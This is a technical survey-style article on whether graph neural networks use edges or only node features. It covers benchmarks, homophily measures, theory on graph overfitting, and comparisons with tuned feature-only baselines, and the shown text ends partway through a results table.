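# Shortcut learning on graph data: do models use the links or only the node features?

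## What graph benchmarks test, and what counts as a shortcut

Graph learning is machine learning on items and the links between them, such as papers that cite one another, atoms that share a bond, or users who answer each other's comments. Researchers compare methods on benchmarks, which are shared datasets with a set task and a set way of scoring. They usually treat a high score as evidence that a model has learned from the links, but this is only safe if the model could not have reached that score without them. In many datasets, each item also has its own description, which may be enough to reach the same score.

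*Open Graph Benchmark* (2020) introduced ogbn-arxiv, a dataset of 169,343 computer science papers and 1,166,243 citation links. A model has to assign each paper to one of 40 subject areas, such as machine learning or operating systems. The papers' authors and arXiv's moderators chose the correct labels by hand. Training uses papers from 2017 and earlier, and the test papers date from 2019 onwards. The citations should help, since papers mostly cite work from their own field. But each paper also comes with 128 numbers that summarise the words of its title and abstract, and those words tend to indicate its subject. A model could therefore classify many papers from these numbers without using the citations.

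Researchers differ on how much they expect the citations to add. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave citation links as an example of edges that hold "information not present in the data X", where X is the descriptions. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more doubtful and suggest that text similarity could track an article's category better than citation patterns do.

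### Attributed graphs and the three tasks

The items in a graph are called nodes, the links between them are edges, and the description attached to a node is its features. A graph whose nodes have features is an attributed graph, which can be written as a pair of matrices, (A, X). The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row of numbers per node. In Cora, a small citation network, A is 2,708 by 2,708 and X has 1,433 columns, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary. "Graph structure" means only the pattern of edges in A.

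Most benchmarks set one of three tasks:

- **Node classification.** There is usually one large graph, with labels for some of its nodes, and the model predicts the labels of the rest. Sorting papers by subject is the standard case.
- **Graph classification.** There are many small graphs with one label each. A molecule is a graph of atoms, and the label might be whether it is toxic.
- **Link prediction.** The researcher hides some edges, and the model has to work out which pairs of nodes they joined.

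Each task has its own version of a model that receives no edges. For a single node, it is typically a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network that takes the node's row of X and returns a prediction. For a link, an MLP can take both nodes' rows. A whole graph is harder because the number of nodes varies and they have no particular order.

Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, supplied the standard answer. Their model, DeepSets, passes each node's features x through a network φ, adds up the results, and passes the total through a second network ρ:

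$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big)$$

A sum is the same in any order, so the prediction is too. Zaheer and colleagues also proved a converse: if the possible elements are countable, as atom types are, then every function of a set that ignores order can be written in this form. For real-valued features, they proved it only for sets of a fixed size. DeepSets is therefore a strong baseline, able in principle to compute anything that depends on the nodes alone. But it doesn't use the links. Ethanol and dimethyl ether, for example, both consist of two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and one oxygen, with different bonds. If the only feature of an atom is its element, DeepSets has to give both molecules the same answer.

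### How a graph neural network combines features and edges

A graph neural network (GNN) updates each node's representation repeatedly, using those of its neighbours. The common name for this is message passing. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, give a general form for one round. Without the index that counts the rounds, it is

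$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(W_1 h_i + W_2 \sum_{j \in N(i)} h_j + b\Big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of numbers that represents node i before the round, and $h_i'$ is the list that replaces it. Before the first round, $h_i$ is the node's own features. N(i) is the set of i's neighbours, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Each round has its own weights W₁ and W₂ and its own constant term b. After one round a node's representation depends on its neighbours, after two rounds on its neighbours' neighbours, and so on. To label a whole graph, the model adds up the final node representations and predicts the label from the total.

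The two weight matrices do different jobs. W₁ acts on the node itself and W₂ acts on the sum over its neighbours. Set W₂ to zero in every round and the sum drops out:

$$h_i' = \sigma\big(W_1 h_i + b\big)$$

A graph neural network whose weights on the neighbour sums are zero is an MLP applied to each node separately. With the summing step at the end, it is a form of DeepSets. Removing the edges has the same effect as zeroing those weights, because every neighbour sum is then empty. *Grables* (Cucumides and Geerts, 2026), which treats the rows of a table as nodes, proves more generally that any message-passing network on a graph without edges reduces to a function of each row's own values.

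A GNN with separate weights can represent any function that the matching feature-only model can. If the GNN still does worse on test data, training failed to find a better solution that the GNN could represent.

This argument fails for the best-known GNN. In the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling, one round is

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(\tilde{D}^{-1/2} \tilde{A} \tilde{D}^{-1/2} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\big), \qquad \tilde{A} = A + I$$

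H stacks all the node representations. Adding the identity matrix I gives every node an edge to itself, and the diagonal matrix D̃, which counts each node's edges, rescales the result. If a node has four neighbours, each of which also has four, then the node and each neighbour have a coefficient of 1/5 in the node's update. A single weight matrix W multiplies this mixture, so shrinking W reduces the contribution of the node's own features as well as its neighbours'.

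An earlier step of Kipf and Welling's derivation has one parameter for the node and another for its neighbours. They replaced the two with a single shared parameter to limit overfitting and reduce computation. They listed the resulting equal treatment as a limitation, and suggested replacing I with λI so that a node could count for more than its neighbours. Even with this change, the neighbours' share approaches zero only as λ goes to infinity.

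### Homophily

Mixing a node with its neighbours does little harm when they are alike. Homophily is the tendency of edges to join similar nodes, which in practice mostly means nodes with the same label. Heterophily is the opposite. *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (Platonov, Babenko and colleagues, 2022) gives citation networks as an example of homophily, and dating networks and fraudsters (who rarely connect to other fraudsters) as examples of heterophily. Under heterophily, a GCN mixes a node with neighbours from other classes. For that reason, *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) recommends encoding a node separately from its neighbours, much as the two-matrix update does.

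The simplest measure, edge homophily, is the fraction of edges whose two ends share a label. It misleads when classes are unequal. Suppose nodes of one class account for 90% of all edge ends, and a second class for the rest. Edges drawn at random would then match labels about 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), with no tendency to match at all. Platonov and colleagues therefore recommend adjusted homophily, which subtracts the chance level and rescales:

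$$h_{adj} = \frac{h_{edge} - \sum_k \bar{p}(k)^2}{1 - \sum_k \bar{p}(k)^2}$$

where p̄(k) is the share of edge ends that belong to class k. In the example it comes out at about zero.

Homophily measures how often edges join nodes with the same label, not how useful those edges are for predicting labels. In a dating network where almost every edge joins a man and a woman, homophily is close to zero, yet a neighbour's label nearly determines the node's own. Platonov and colleagues propose label informativeness to measure how much a neighbour's label reveals about a node's. Conversely, the edges in a strongly homophilous citation network may add almost nothing if the abstracts are already enough to predict each paper's subject.

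### Shortcut learning

The idea of a shortcut comes from general work on neural networks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from moons. During training, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network does well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes move, it can only guess, because it had learned only their positions.

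Benchmarks hid the problem because they commonly split one dataset at random, so the test examples follow the same distribution as the training examples. An overfitted rule, which fits only the training data, fails such a test. A shortcut passes and fails only on data that differ systematically, where the intended rule still works. In a citation benchmark, the test papers normally have abstracts as informative as those of the training papers, so the score doesn't show whether a model relies on words or citations. The ogbn-arxiv benchmark splits papers by date, which makes the test harder but leaves both cues in place.

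One remedy that Geirhos and colleagues recommend is to test whether a baseline that lacks the intended information does better than it should, for example by having a model answer questions about a film without receiving the film. For graphs, such a baseline is an MLP or DeepSets.

A rule is a shortcut if it meets two conditions: it scores well without the ability under test, and it fails when circumstances change. A strong baseline establishes only the first condition. Sorting papers by their abstracts is sensible and might keep working for years. If it does, the benchmark is a poor test of learning from links, but the model has no obvious fault.

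The definition of a shortcut is in some dispute, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal one. On a causal reading, a shortcut is a feature whose correlation with the label is non-causal and therefore becomes unreliable when the process behind the data changes. Oddly, by this definition the citations in ogbn-arxiv look more like the shortcut than the words of the abstracts do. The authors and moderators who assign subjects presumably go by what a paper is about, so the words of its abstract are arguably closer to the cause of the label than its citations are.

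### Information, need and use

Much of the confusion about graph benchmarks comes from treating three questions as one. *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants* (von Moos, Alain and Rieck, 2026) criticizes current practice for making it hard to tell whether a model learns from the graph, or whether it needs to. A third question, about the data alone, underlies both.

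Do the edges carry information about the label that the features don't? In symbols, does P(y | X, A) differ from P(y | X), where y is the label, X the features and A the edges? The information in edges and features can overlap. Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Exact Generalisation Error Exposes Benchmarks Skew Graph Neural Networks Success (or Failure)*, call this overlap alignment and argue that aligned datasets favour architectures that rely on it. Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025), in *No Metric to Rule Them All*, set a standard for good datasets that includes having structure and features that are both relevant to the task and complement each other without being redundant.

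A benchmark needs structure when no model can reach the same score from the features alone. This is a stronger condition than structure being informative. Suppose a paper's abstract makes it 70% likely to be about machine learning, and its citations raise that to 80%. The citations are informative, but the best guess is machine learning either way, so using them doesn't improve a score that only counts correct guesses.

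Some targets depend on graph structure by definition. Cucumides and Geerts give the example of a payment card used more than N times within a time window. No single transaction's row contains that fact, so a model that handles rows one at a time cannot represent it. Such a model might still score well on a benchmark if heavily used cards also happened to show unusual transaction amounts.

*Does this particular model use the edges?* A trained model uses the edges if its predictions change when the edges change. This doesn't follow from the other two answers, because a weak model can ignore edges that are necessary for a good score.

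Comparing scores gives limited evidence about whether a benchmark requires the edges or whether a GNN uses them. If a feature-only model matches the best GNN on a benchmark, that score can be reached without the edges. If it falls short, a better feature-only model might still close the gap, so it is much harder to show that the edges are needed than that they are not. A tie also doesn't show that the GNN ignored the edges, since they may have helped it on some nodes and hurt it on others.

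A model can rely on features when the benchmark was supposed to test structure, but it can also rely on edges that are irrelevant to the answer. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues call the second problem graph overfitting, which occurs when a model uses the graph even though ignoring it would give better predictions. In one of their examples, the task is to predict a molecule's molar mass, which depends only on its atoms, not on how they are bonded. In another, a user's postcode predicts income so well that the user's social ties add little. They prove that training need not discard useless edges, even with unlimited data.

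### The datasets that recur

The same few families of datasets appear throughout this literature. *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Amazon Computers, Amazon Photo and Coauthor graphs. Most of the graph classification datasets come from *TUDataset* (Morris, Kriege and colleagues, 2020), a collection of more than 120.

| Family | Nodes and edges | Node features | Label |
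|---|---|---|---|
| Citation networks (Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed, ogbn-arxiv) | Papers; citations | Words of the text | Subject |
| Co-purchase networks (Amazon Computers, Amazon Photo, ogbn-products) | Products; bought together | Words of reviews or descriptions | Product category |
| Co-author networks (Coauthor CS, Coauthor Physics) | Researchers; joint papers | Keywords of their papers | Field of study |
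| Small molecules (MUTAG, NCI1, ZINC) | Atoms; bonds | Type of atom | Toxicity, activity or another chemical property |
| Proteins (PROTEINS, ENZYMES, DD) | Parts of the protein; closeness in sequence or space | Type of part, sometimes with physical and chemical values | Enzyme or not, or class of enzyme |
| Social threads (the REDDIT sets) | Users; replies | None | Kind of forum, or which one |
| Collaboration networks (COLLAB, IMDB) | Researchers or actors; collaborations | None | Research field or film genre |

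The first three families are for node classification, and the others are mainly for predictions about whole graphs. When nodes have no features, researchers have to supply some, because a GNN needs numerical inputs. Morris and colleagues gave their neural networks each node's degree, which is the number of its neighbours. Degree depends on the edges, so a set model that receives it as a feature has some information about the graph's structure.

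## Theory and synthetic tasks: when edges are redundant and when training uses them anyway

On a real benchmark, nobody knows exactly how the labels depend on the features and the edges. In a synthetic task, the researcher chooses that rule and so knows whether using the edges can improve predictions. If the rule and the network are simple enough, researchers can also prove what the best predictor would do and what training will produce instead.

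### When an ideal predictor can ignore the edges

Edges are redundant if the label y is independent of the edges A given the features X, so that P(y | X, A) = P(y | X). An ideal predictor, meaning one that knows these probabilities exactly, makes the same predictions with or without redundant edges, such as the bonds when the task is to predict molar mass. Manir and Oates (2026), in *ASEHybrid*, state the condition in terms of information:

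$$I(y; A \mid X) = H(y \mid X) - H(y \mid X, A)$$

Here H(y | X) is the uncertainty about the label that remains given the features, and H(y | X, A) is the uncertainty that remains given both the features and the edges. If the difference is zero, the edges cannot lower the error of the best possible predictor.

Manir and Oates also make the converse claim, that a graph model can improve on a feature-only one whenever the difference is above zero. This holds under log loss, which grades the probabilities a model assigns, because using the edges lowers the best achievable loss by exactly I(y; A | X). It can fail under accuracy, because informative edges may not change which label is most likely.

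Whether the edges are redundant also depends on what X contains. Manir and Oates allow X to include positional encodings, which are coordinates that describe a node's place in the graph and are computed from the edges. If the edges are then redundant given X, this may only mean that X already summarizes them well.

Label informativeness, proposed by Platonov and colleagues, can't detect redundancy because it leaves out the features. It can also miss edges that are essential. In *Investigating the Interplay between Features and Structures in Graph Learning*, Castellana and Errica (2023) built a task in which each node has one of four hidden states and a noisy reading of that state as its feature. The edges are random, and a node's label is the most common state among its neighbours. Label informativeness is 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1, because one neighbour's label reveals almost nothing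 about the node's own. The node's own feature is almost as uninformative, at 0.0093 on a similar scale. But a model that uses the edges to read the neighbours' features can work out the label. In a harder version with two states, the label is whether the number of neighbours in the second state is odd or even.

Castellana and Errica point out that earlier work on when graphs help mostly assumed that node features already separate the classes to some extent. The next example makes the same assumption, which fits citation benchmarks better than it fits tasks like theirs.

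### Averaging with neighbours can help or hurt

Suppose each node belongs to one of two classes and has a single number as its feature. The number is +m for the first class and −m for the second, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each node has four neighbours, and each neighbour shares its class with probability 0.8. A feature-only model predicts the class from the sign of the node's own number. A graph model averages that number with the four neighbours' numbers and predicts the class from the sign of the average. One round of a GCN mixes features in this way when all nodes have the same degree.

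When m = 1, averaging raises accuracy from 84.1% to 88.9%. When m = 3, it lowers accuracy from 99.9% to 96.1%.

This happens because the average depends on how many neighbours share the node's class. If k of the four do, the average for a node of the first class is centred on m(2k − 3)/5, with a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45.

| Neighbours in the same class | Share of nodes | Centre of the average | Accuracy at m = 1 | Accuracy at m = 3 |
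|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41.0% | m | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 0.6m | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 0.2m | 67.3% | 91.0% |
| 1 | 2.6% | −0.2m | 32.7% | 9.0% |
| 0 | 0.2% | −0.6m | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| All nodes, averaging | | | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| All nodes, own feature only | | | 84.1% | 99.9% |

Averaging helps the 82% of nodes with three or four matching neighbours and harms the rest. At m = 1 it helps the first group a lot, because noise often pushes a node's own number to the wrong side of zero. At m = 3 this almost never happens, so averaging barely helps that group but still harms the other nodes. The two methods are equally accurate at about m = 1.5. However large m becomes, averaging never exceeds 97.3% accuracy, because 2.7% of nodes have at least three neighbours from the other class.

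### The contextual stochastic block model

Theorists study a general version of this example called the contextual stochastic block model. Any two nodes share an edge with probability p if they belong to the same class and q if they don't. Each class's features follow a bell curve around that class's mean. In *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification*, Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2021) studied when a flat boundary can put every node on the correct side, with and without averaging features over neighbors.

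Averaging multiplies the gap between the class means by (p − q)/(p + q), which is 0.6 in the example above, but it also divides the variance of the noise by roughly the number of neighbours, D. The standard deviation therefore falls by a factor of about √D, so averaging makes the classes easier to separate when D is large. With 100 neighbours, the gap shrinks to 0.6 of its original size while the noise shrinks to a tenth. Baranwal and colleagues proved that averaging can make classes separable when their means are closer by a factor of about √D than a boundary based on features alone would require.

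The theorem requires a typical node's degree to grow faster than the square of the logarithm of the number of nodes. When each node has hundreds of neighbours, the share from its own class hardly varies between nodes, so few nodes have a misleading neighbourhood. With four neighbours, the share varies a lot, which causes the errors at m = 3.

Their simulations show the reversal even in dense graphs. The training graphs had 400 nodes with about 120 neighbours each, and q varied in the test graphs. With class means as close as at m = 1, averaging gave much lower error than the features alone, even when q was near p. With means as far apart as at m = 8, the error from averaging rose as q approached p and eventually exceeded the error from the features alone. The 2021 paper states that averaging can be a disadvantage when the graph is noisy and the features are clean.

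A second theorem in the paper shows that a classifier trained on graphs with one pair of edge probabilities also works on graphs with other pairs, provided that p still exceeds q by a clear margin. Averaging changes the distance between the class means but not the line they lie on, so the same boundary still divides them. If q exceeded p in the new graphs, most of a node's neighbours would come from the other class, the two averages would swap sides, and the old boundary would misclassify most nodes. Testing on graphs of different densities would not reveal this weakness as long as the graphs were all homophilous.

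None of this means that the edges were useless at m = 3. A better rule could still have gained something from them. Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2023), in *Optimality of Message-Passing Architectures for Sparse Graphs*, derived the best possible rule for graphs in which nodes have few neighbours. It adds up evidence in the form of log-odds. The node's own feature x contributes log ψ(x), where ψ(x) is how many times likelier x is under the first class than under the second. Each direct neighbour contributes

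$$\log\frac{(1-\Gamma) + \psi(x)(1+\Gamma)}{(1+\Gamma) + \psi(x)(1-\Gamma)}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{p-q}{p+q}$$

where x is now the neighbour's feature and p is at least q. (The full rule also includes more distant nodes, with Γ raised to the power of their distance.)

In the worked example Γ is 0.6, so each neighbour can contribute at most log 4, about 1.4, in either direction. This is because even a neighbour whose class is clear shares that class with the node only 80% of the time. The node's own evidence has no such limit and is typically 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 at m = 3. Four neighbours that all point the other way can subtract at most 5.5, so a typical node keeps the right label. Neighbours can change the label only when the node's own feature is close to zero. With their contributions limited this way, they cut the error rate from about 0.13% to about 0.05%, whereas plain averaging raised it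 to 3.9%. The damage at m = 3 therefore comes from the averaging, which gives each neighbour's number the same weight as the node's own.

At Γ = 0, every neighbour's contribution is log 1, or zero, and the optimal rule reduces to a feature-only classifier. As Γ approaches 1, the rule becomes a plain sum over the neighbourhood, much like a GCN. In simulations with 10,000 nodes, it beat both an MLP and a GCN at values of Γ between these extremes, but Baranwal and colleagues had set its parameters by hand. They proved that a message-passing network can represent the optimal rule, including when that rule ignores a useless graph, but did not show that training would find it.

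### What gradient descent does with useless edges

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues studied training on graph classification tasks where the labels depend only on the node features. They used a network simple enough to analyse by hand, with one round of message passing, no nonlinear function and no constant term. It sums its outputs over the nodes to give each graph one score, and the sign of that score is the predicted label. The true label is the sign of w*·Σxᵢ, where w* is a fixed weight vector and Σxᵢ is the sum of the feature vectors of all the nodes.

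When the network adds up every node's neighbour sum, each node's features appear once for every neighbour it has. The score is therefore

$$s = w_1 \cdot \sum_i x_i + w_2 \cdot \sum_i \deg(i)\, x_i$$

where deg(i) is the degree of node i. The graph enters only through the degrees, and the network can ignore it by setting w₂ to zero.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error on the training data. Often many settings of the weights fit those data perfectly, and the method has a systematic preference among them. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues apply a 2018 theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues, from which it follows that this network converges to the solution of a max-margin problem:

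$$\min_{w_1, w_2} \|w_1\|^2 + \|w_2\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y\,s \ge 1 \text{ for every training graph}$$

Among the weights that classify every training graph correctly with some margin, training picks those with the smallest sum of squares. This seems to favor simplicity, so one might expect it to remove the useless weights.

It does the opposite when every node has the same degree r. Such graphs are called r-regular, and on them the score simplifies to

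$$s = (w_1 + r\,w_2) \cdot \sum_i x_i$$

The training data now constrain only the combination u = w₁ + r·w₂. A solution that ignores the graph, with w₁ = u and w₂ = 0, has total squared weight ‖u‖². The smallest possible total is ‖u‖²/(1 + r²), reached when w₂ = r·w₁, and this relation is the paper's central lemma. On 10-regular graphs, the solution that ignores the edges therefore needs 101 times as much squared weight as the one that training leads to. The neighbour sums are large, so a unit of weight on them changes the score ten times as much as a unit on the node's own features.

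More data can't correct this, because the two solutions give identical labels on every 10-regular graph. As a check, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained linear networks with one and two rounds on regular graphs, and in each case the ratio between the two sets of weights converged to r.

### A failure that regular graphs cannot reveal

Whether the misplaced weight does any harm depends on the graphs that come later. Suppose the network trains on r-regular graphs and then receives graphs in which every node has some other degree, r′. Its score becomes

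$$s = (1 + r\,r')\; w_1 \cdot \sum_i x_i$$

The factor in brackets is positive, so the sign stays correct. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that, with unlimited training data, the network makes no errors on regular graphs of any degree.

They also prove that there are graph distributions on which the same training produces an error rate of at least 25%, even though the features and the true rule have not changed. The proof uses star graphs, whose only edges connect one central node to each of the others. In a star of n nodes, the centre has degree n − 1 and the rest have degree 1. As n grows, the centre's feature comes to dominate the learned score. But the true label depends equally on all n nodes, so the centre's feature becomes less and less informative about it, and the predictions approach random guessing.

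Suppose each node has one number as its feature, the true label is the sign of the sum of these numbers, and the network is trained on 10-regular graphs. The lemma gives w₂ = 10w₁, so the network weights each node in proportion to 1 + 10 × its degree. Suppose a test graph has 11 nodes at +1, all linked to one another, and 20 isolated nodes at −1. The true sum is 11 − 20 = −9, so the correct label is negative. But each linked node has degree 10 and a relative weight of 101, while each isolated node has a relative weight of 1. The learned score is therefore proportional to 11 × 101 − 20 = 1,091, and the network classifies the graph as positive by a wide margin. The graph would need at least 1,112 isolated nodes for the network to classify it as negative.

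Only test graphs whose nodes have unequal degrees can expose this fault. A test set of regular graphs, whether of degree 10 or any other degree, would not reveal it. Deleting all the edges at test time wouldn't either, because a graph without edges is regular with degree zero. The score becomes 101 times smaller but keeps its sign, so the accuracy stays at 100%. Someone who ran only the edge-deletion test would conclude that the network did not depend on the edges.

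In the paper's own test, accuracy fell only when node degrees were more than moderately unequal. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained a linear network on 5-regular graphs of 20 nodes, then kept the node features of the test graphs fixed and varied only the edges. Accuracy was 100% on regular graphs of degree 10 and 15 and on random graphs at three densities, where degrees differ only moderately. It fell to 98.0% and 93.2% on two sets of graphs grown by preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to connect to nodes that already have many edges, and to 75.9% on stars.

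They also give a sufficient condition for a correct answer. It splits the score into the part that a regular graph would produce and a remainder due to unequal degrees, and requires the remainder to be no larger than the regular part for some choice of r′. Every correctly classified test graph met the condition. This is weak evidence, because one may choose r′ after seeing the graph, and a large r′ makes the regular part large, so nearly any correctly classified graph will meet it. The condition is more useful for describing what goes wrong than for predicting it.

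The learned rule meets both conditions for a shortcut, although here the shortcut uses the edges and the intended rule uses only the features.

### The cost on ordinary test data

The theorems concern a shift to new kinds of graphs. In the Sum experiment, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues measured how much useless edges hurt performance when the test graphs resemble the training graphs. Each graph had 20 nodes, each with 128 random features, and the label was again based on a weighted sum of the features. Any two nodes shared an edge with probability 0.5, regardless of the features or the label. The network had one round of message passing, a nonlinear function and about 16,000 parameters, far more than it needed.

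The same architecture reached 94.5% accuracy when trained with the edges (standard deviation 0.9 over ten runs) and 97.5% when trained without them (0.7). The network with edges could also have represented the better solution, so the three-point gap measures graph overfitting. Networks without edges also did better on two real protein datasets, Proteins and Enzymes.

The formula for the score suggests why accuracy falls. Nodes in these random graphs have 9.5 neighbours on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the degree-weighted sum is a slightly distorted copy of the plain sum, roughly 9.5 times as large. A training method that favours small weights will rely on the larger, distorted copy. This is only a rough account, because the full network is nonlinear. The distortion produces errors that more data could reveal, so random graphs, unlike regular graphs, provide some evidence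 against using the edges.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues measured the ratio of the size of the neighbour weights to the size of the weights on the node itself. They repeated the experiment with regular graphs, stars, random graphs and preferential-attachment graphs, keeping the node features the same. The ratio was zero for empty graphs, where the neighbour weights received no training. In every other case it was above 1, meaning that the networks put more weight on the useless neighbour inputs than on the node's own useful features.

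But the ratio doesn't measure harm. Regular graphs gave the best accuracy at every training set size, even though networks trained on them did not have small neighbour weights. On a regular graph, those weights multiply an exact copy of the right answer, so they do harm only when degrees are unequal. Weight norms can show that a network has not discarded the edges, but measuring any harm requires testing the network on suitable data.

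Accuracy also varied with the kind of graph in networks that use attention to weight each node's neighbours, in a graph transformer, and in a version of the task that required a label for each node. In each case, a network that ignored the edges would have scored the same whatever graph it received.

### Predicting links from random features

The Sum task gives a GNN edges that it should ignore. By contrast, Katsman, Lou and Gilbert (2024), in *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks*, built a dataset where the features are useless and only the edges can help. The dataset, WS1000, is a single Watts–Strogatz graph, a common model of social networks in which a few steps connect almost any two people. Its 1,000 nodes start in a ring, each joined to its four nearest nodes, and each edge is then redirected to a random node with probability 0.5. Each node has 1,000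 random numbers as features, unrelated to its position.

The task is link prediction, scored by AUC, which is the probability (here in per cent) that the model ranks a randomly chosen true link above a randomly chosen unlinked pair. Guessing gives 50. After careful tuning, the MLP scored 49.1 (standard deviation 2.2) and the GCN 54.7 (0.4).

The MLP's failure is a sound negative control, but it was certain in advance, because random features contain no information about which nodes are linked. The GCN's score is meant to be the positive control, showing that a model with access to the graph can do the task. It is a very weak one, because a score of 54.7 means that the GCN ranks a true link above a false one about 55 times in 100, so it has learned only a little from the graph.

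Part of the reason is that about half of the links lead to random nodes, which no method can predict well. Even a predictor that knew every node's place on the original ring would rank the surviving ring links near the top and guess at the others, for an AUC of about 75. The GCN had to infer what it could about those positions from the remaining edges. Without a stronger graph method for comparison, we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the GCN and how much from the graph. A benchmark on which the standard graph model barely beats chance is of little use for ranking graph models. On three real social networks that Katsman and colleagues recommend alongside this benchmark, the GCN's AUC was above 80.

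Castellana and Errica's tasks are better designed for a positive control. The label is a fixed function of the neighbours' hidden states, so a graph model that infers those states correctly can predict the label. A low score would therefore suggest a problem with the model rather than randomness in the labels.

Katsman and colleagues then let the features follow the graph. They picked a random starting node, worked outwards from it step by step, and gave each new node the features

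$$x_{\text{child}} = \gamma\, x_{\text{parent}} + z$$

where the parent is the node that led to it and z is fresh noise. When γ is 0 the features are independent of the graph, and as γ increases, linked nodes look more alike. The MLP's score climbed past the GCN's 54.7 and levelled off at around 60 once γ reached 0.6. It received no edges at any point. The features had come to contain a record of some of them.

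This clearly shows that features can leak structure, which is the explanation Katsman and colleagues prefer for the strong MLP scores on real benchmarks. The leak was partial, since the procedure links 999 pairs as parent and child while the graph has about 2,000 edges. The comparison with the GCN is not fair, because the researchers tuned a new MLP for each value of γ and describe no matching runs for the GCN, which might also have improved with better features.

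### A borrowed rule inside a trained network

In all these tasks, researchers inferred what a network had learned from its scores or from the overall size of its weights. Sometimes they can read the rule directly. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding circuits, the small sets of connections inside a GNN that carry out particular computations.

Researchers trained one network both to compute the length of the shortest path from a starting node to other nodes and to decide which nodes could be reached from it. The network had two rounds of message passing, so information could travel at most two edges. The training graphs had at most six nodes. The test set contained hundreds of random graphs with up to 200 nodes, along with tree-shaped graphs that supplied more unreachable nodes. The network's accuracy on reachability was 1.00 on this test set.

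To find the circuit, He and colleagues fed the network corrupted inputs, with every edge length set to zero and the marks for the starting node reversed. They estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the resulting change in output, and assembled the most important connections into complete paths from input to output. Of 18,432 connections, 11 were enough to reproduce the behaviour. Those 11 alone gave 98.3% accuracy on reachability, while the rest of the network classified every node as reachable and scored 82.0%.

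The circuit was almost identical to the one for shortest paths alone. The network had not learned a separate procedure for reachability. It computed this from h, its internal number for path length:

$$\text{reachability score} = -0.2927\,h + 2.6463$$

The score is positive, meaning "reachable", when h is below about 9. This works because the network initially sets the distance to 1,000 for every node except the starting one. An unreachable node never receives a smaller value, so its h stays high.

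Using path length is sensible, since a node is reachable exactly when it has a path of finite length, but the cut-off is a mistake. Reachability doesn't depend on how long a path's edges are, yet by this formula a reachable node with a long enough path should be classified as unreachable. The test graphs evidently contained no such cases. He and colleagues describe the shortcut as "invisible even to a large out-of-distribution test set". They found the same behaviour when they trained from other random starting weights.

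The network used the edges throughout, so its shortcut replaced one structural task with another, rather than replacing structure with node features. For graph benchmarks, this means a test set can differ from the training data in size and shape without exposing the shortcut. Testing the network trained on 10-regular graphs on regular graphs of a new degree has the same limitation. In both cases the rule was visible in the weights, which also indicate what kind of new graph would make it fail.

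Synthetic tasks can show that a failure is possible and how it happens, but not how common it is. To prove their theorem, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues needed only one pair of graph distributions on which training goes wrong, and they chose the pair to make the proof work. Real molecules and citation networks are not regular graphs, their features are not independent random numbers, and their edges usually carry at least some information about the label. No one knows P(y | X, A) for ogbn-arxiv, so researchers can only investigate whether its edges are redundant by training models with and without them.

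## Node classification compared with models that see only features

On a real dataset, researchers estimate how much the edges help by training a GNN on the features and edges, training another model on the features alone, and comparing their test scores. The difference reflects the edges only if little else differs, so both models need the same split, the same features and an equally thorough hyperparameter search.

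Hyperparameters are settings such as the size of the network and the learning rate. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026), for example, searches them carefully, giving each baseline 50 trials and reporting the test score of the trial with the best validation accuracy. It also lets the feature-only baselines compute word statistics from the texts of unlabelled nodes, because a GNN has access to those texts too.

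*GraphLand* (Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) also matches the architectures of the networks it compares. Its feature-only network, ResMLP, has the same layers as its GNNs except for the step that combines information from neighbours. Comparing them isolates what the edges add to one kind of network, though another feature-only model might still do better than ResMLP.

Published comparisons often report a lower score for a method than earlier papers did. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method scored significantly lower than another paper had already reported. Some of these differences may come from mismatched splits, which the extraction does not always catch. If the understated method is the feature-only baseline, the edges will look more valuable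 than they are.

### A tuned MLP on seven datasets

Katsman and colleagues ran an automated search for good MLP settings on seven of the most common node classification datasets. They averaged accuracy over five trials and compared it with scores from earlier papers.

| Dataset | Published MLP | Tuned MLP | Published GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Computers | 44.9 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| Amazon Photo | 69.6 | 88.0 | 91.2 |
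| Coauthor CS | 88.3 | 92.8 | 91.1 |
| Coauthor Physics | 88.9 | 94.8 | 92.8 |
| PubMed | 74.2 | 86.8 | 78.8 |
| Cora | 61.6 | 69.4 | 81.3 |

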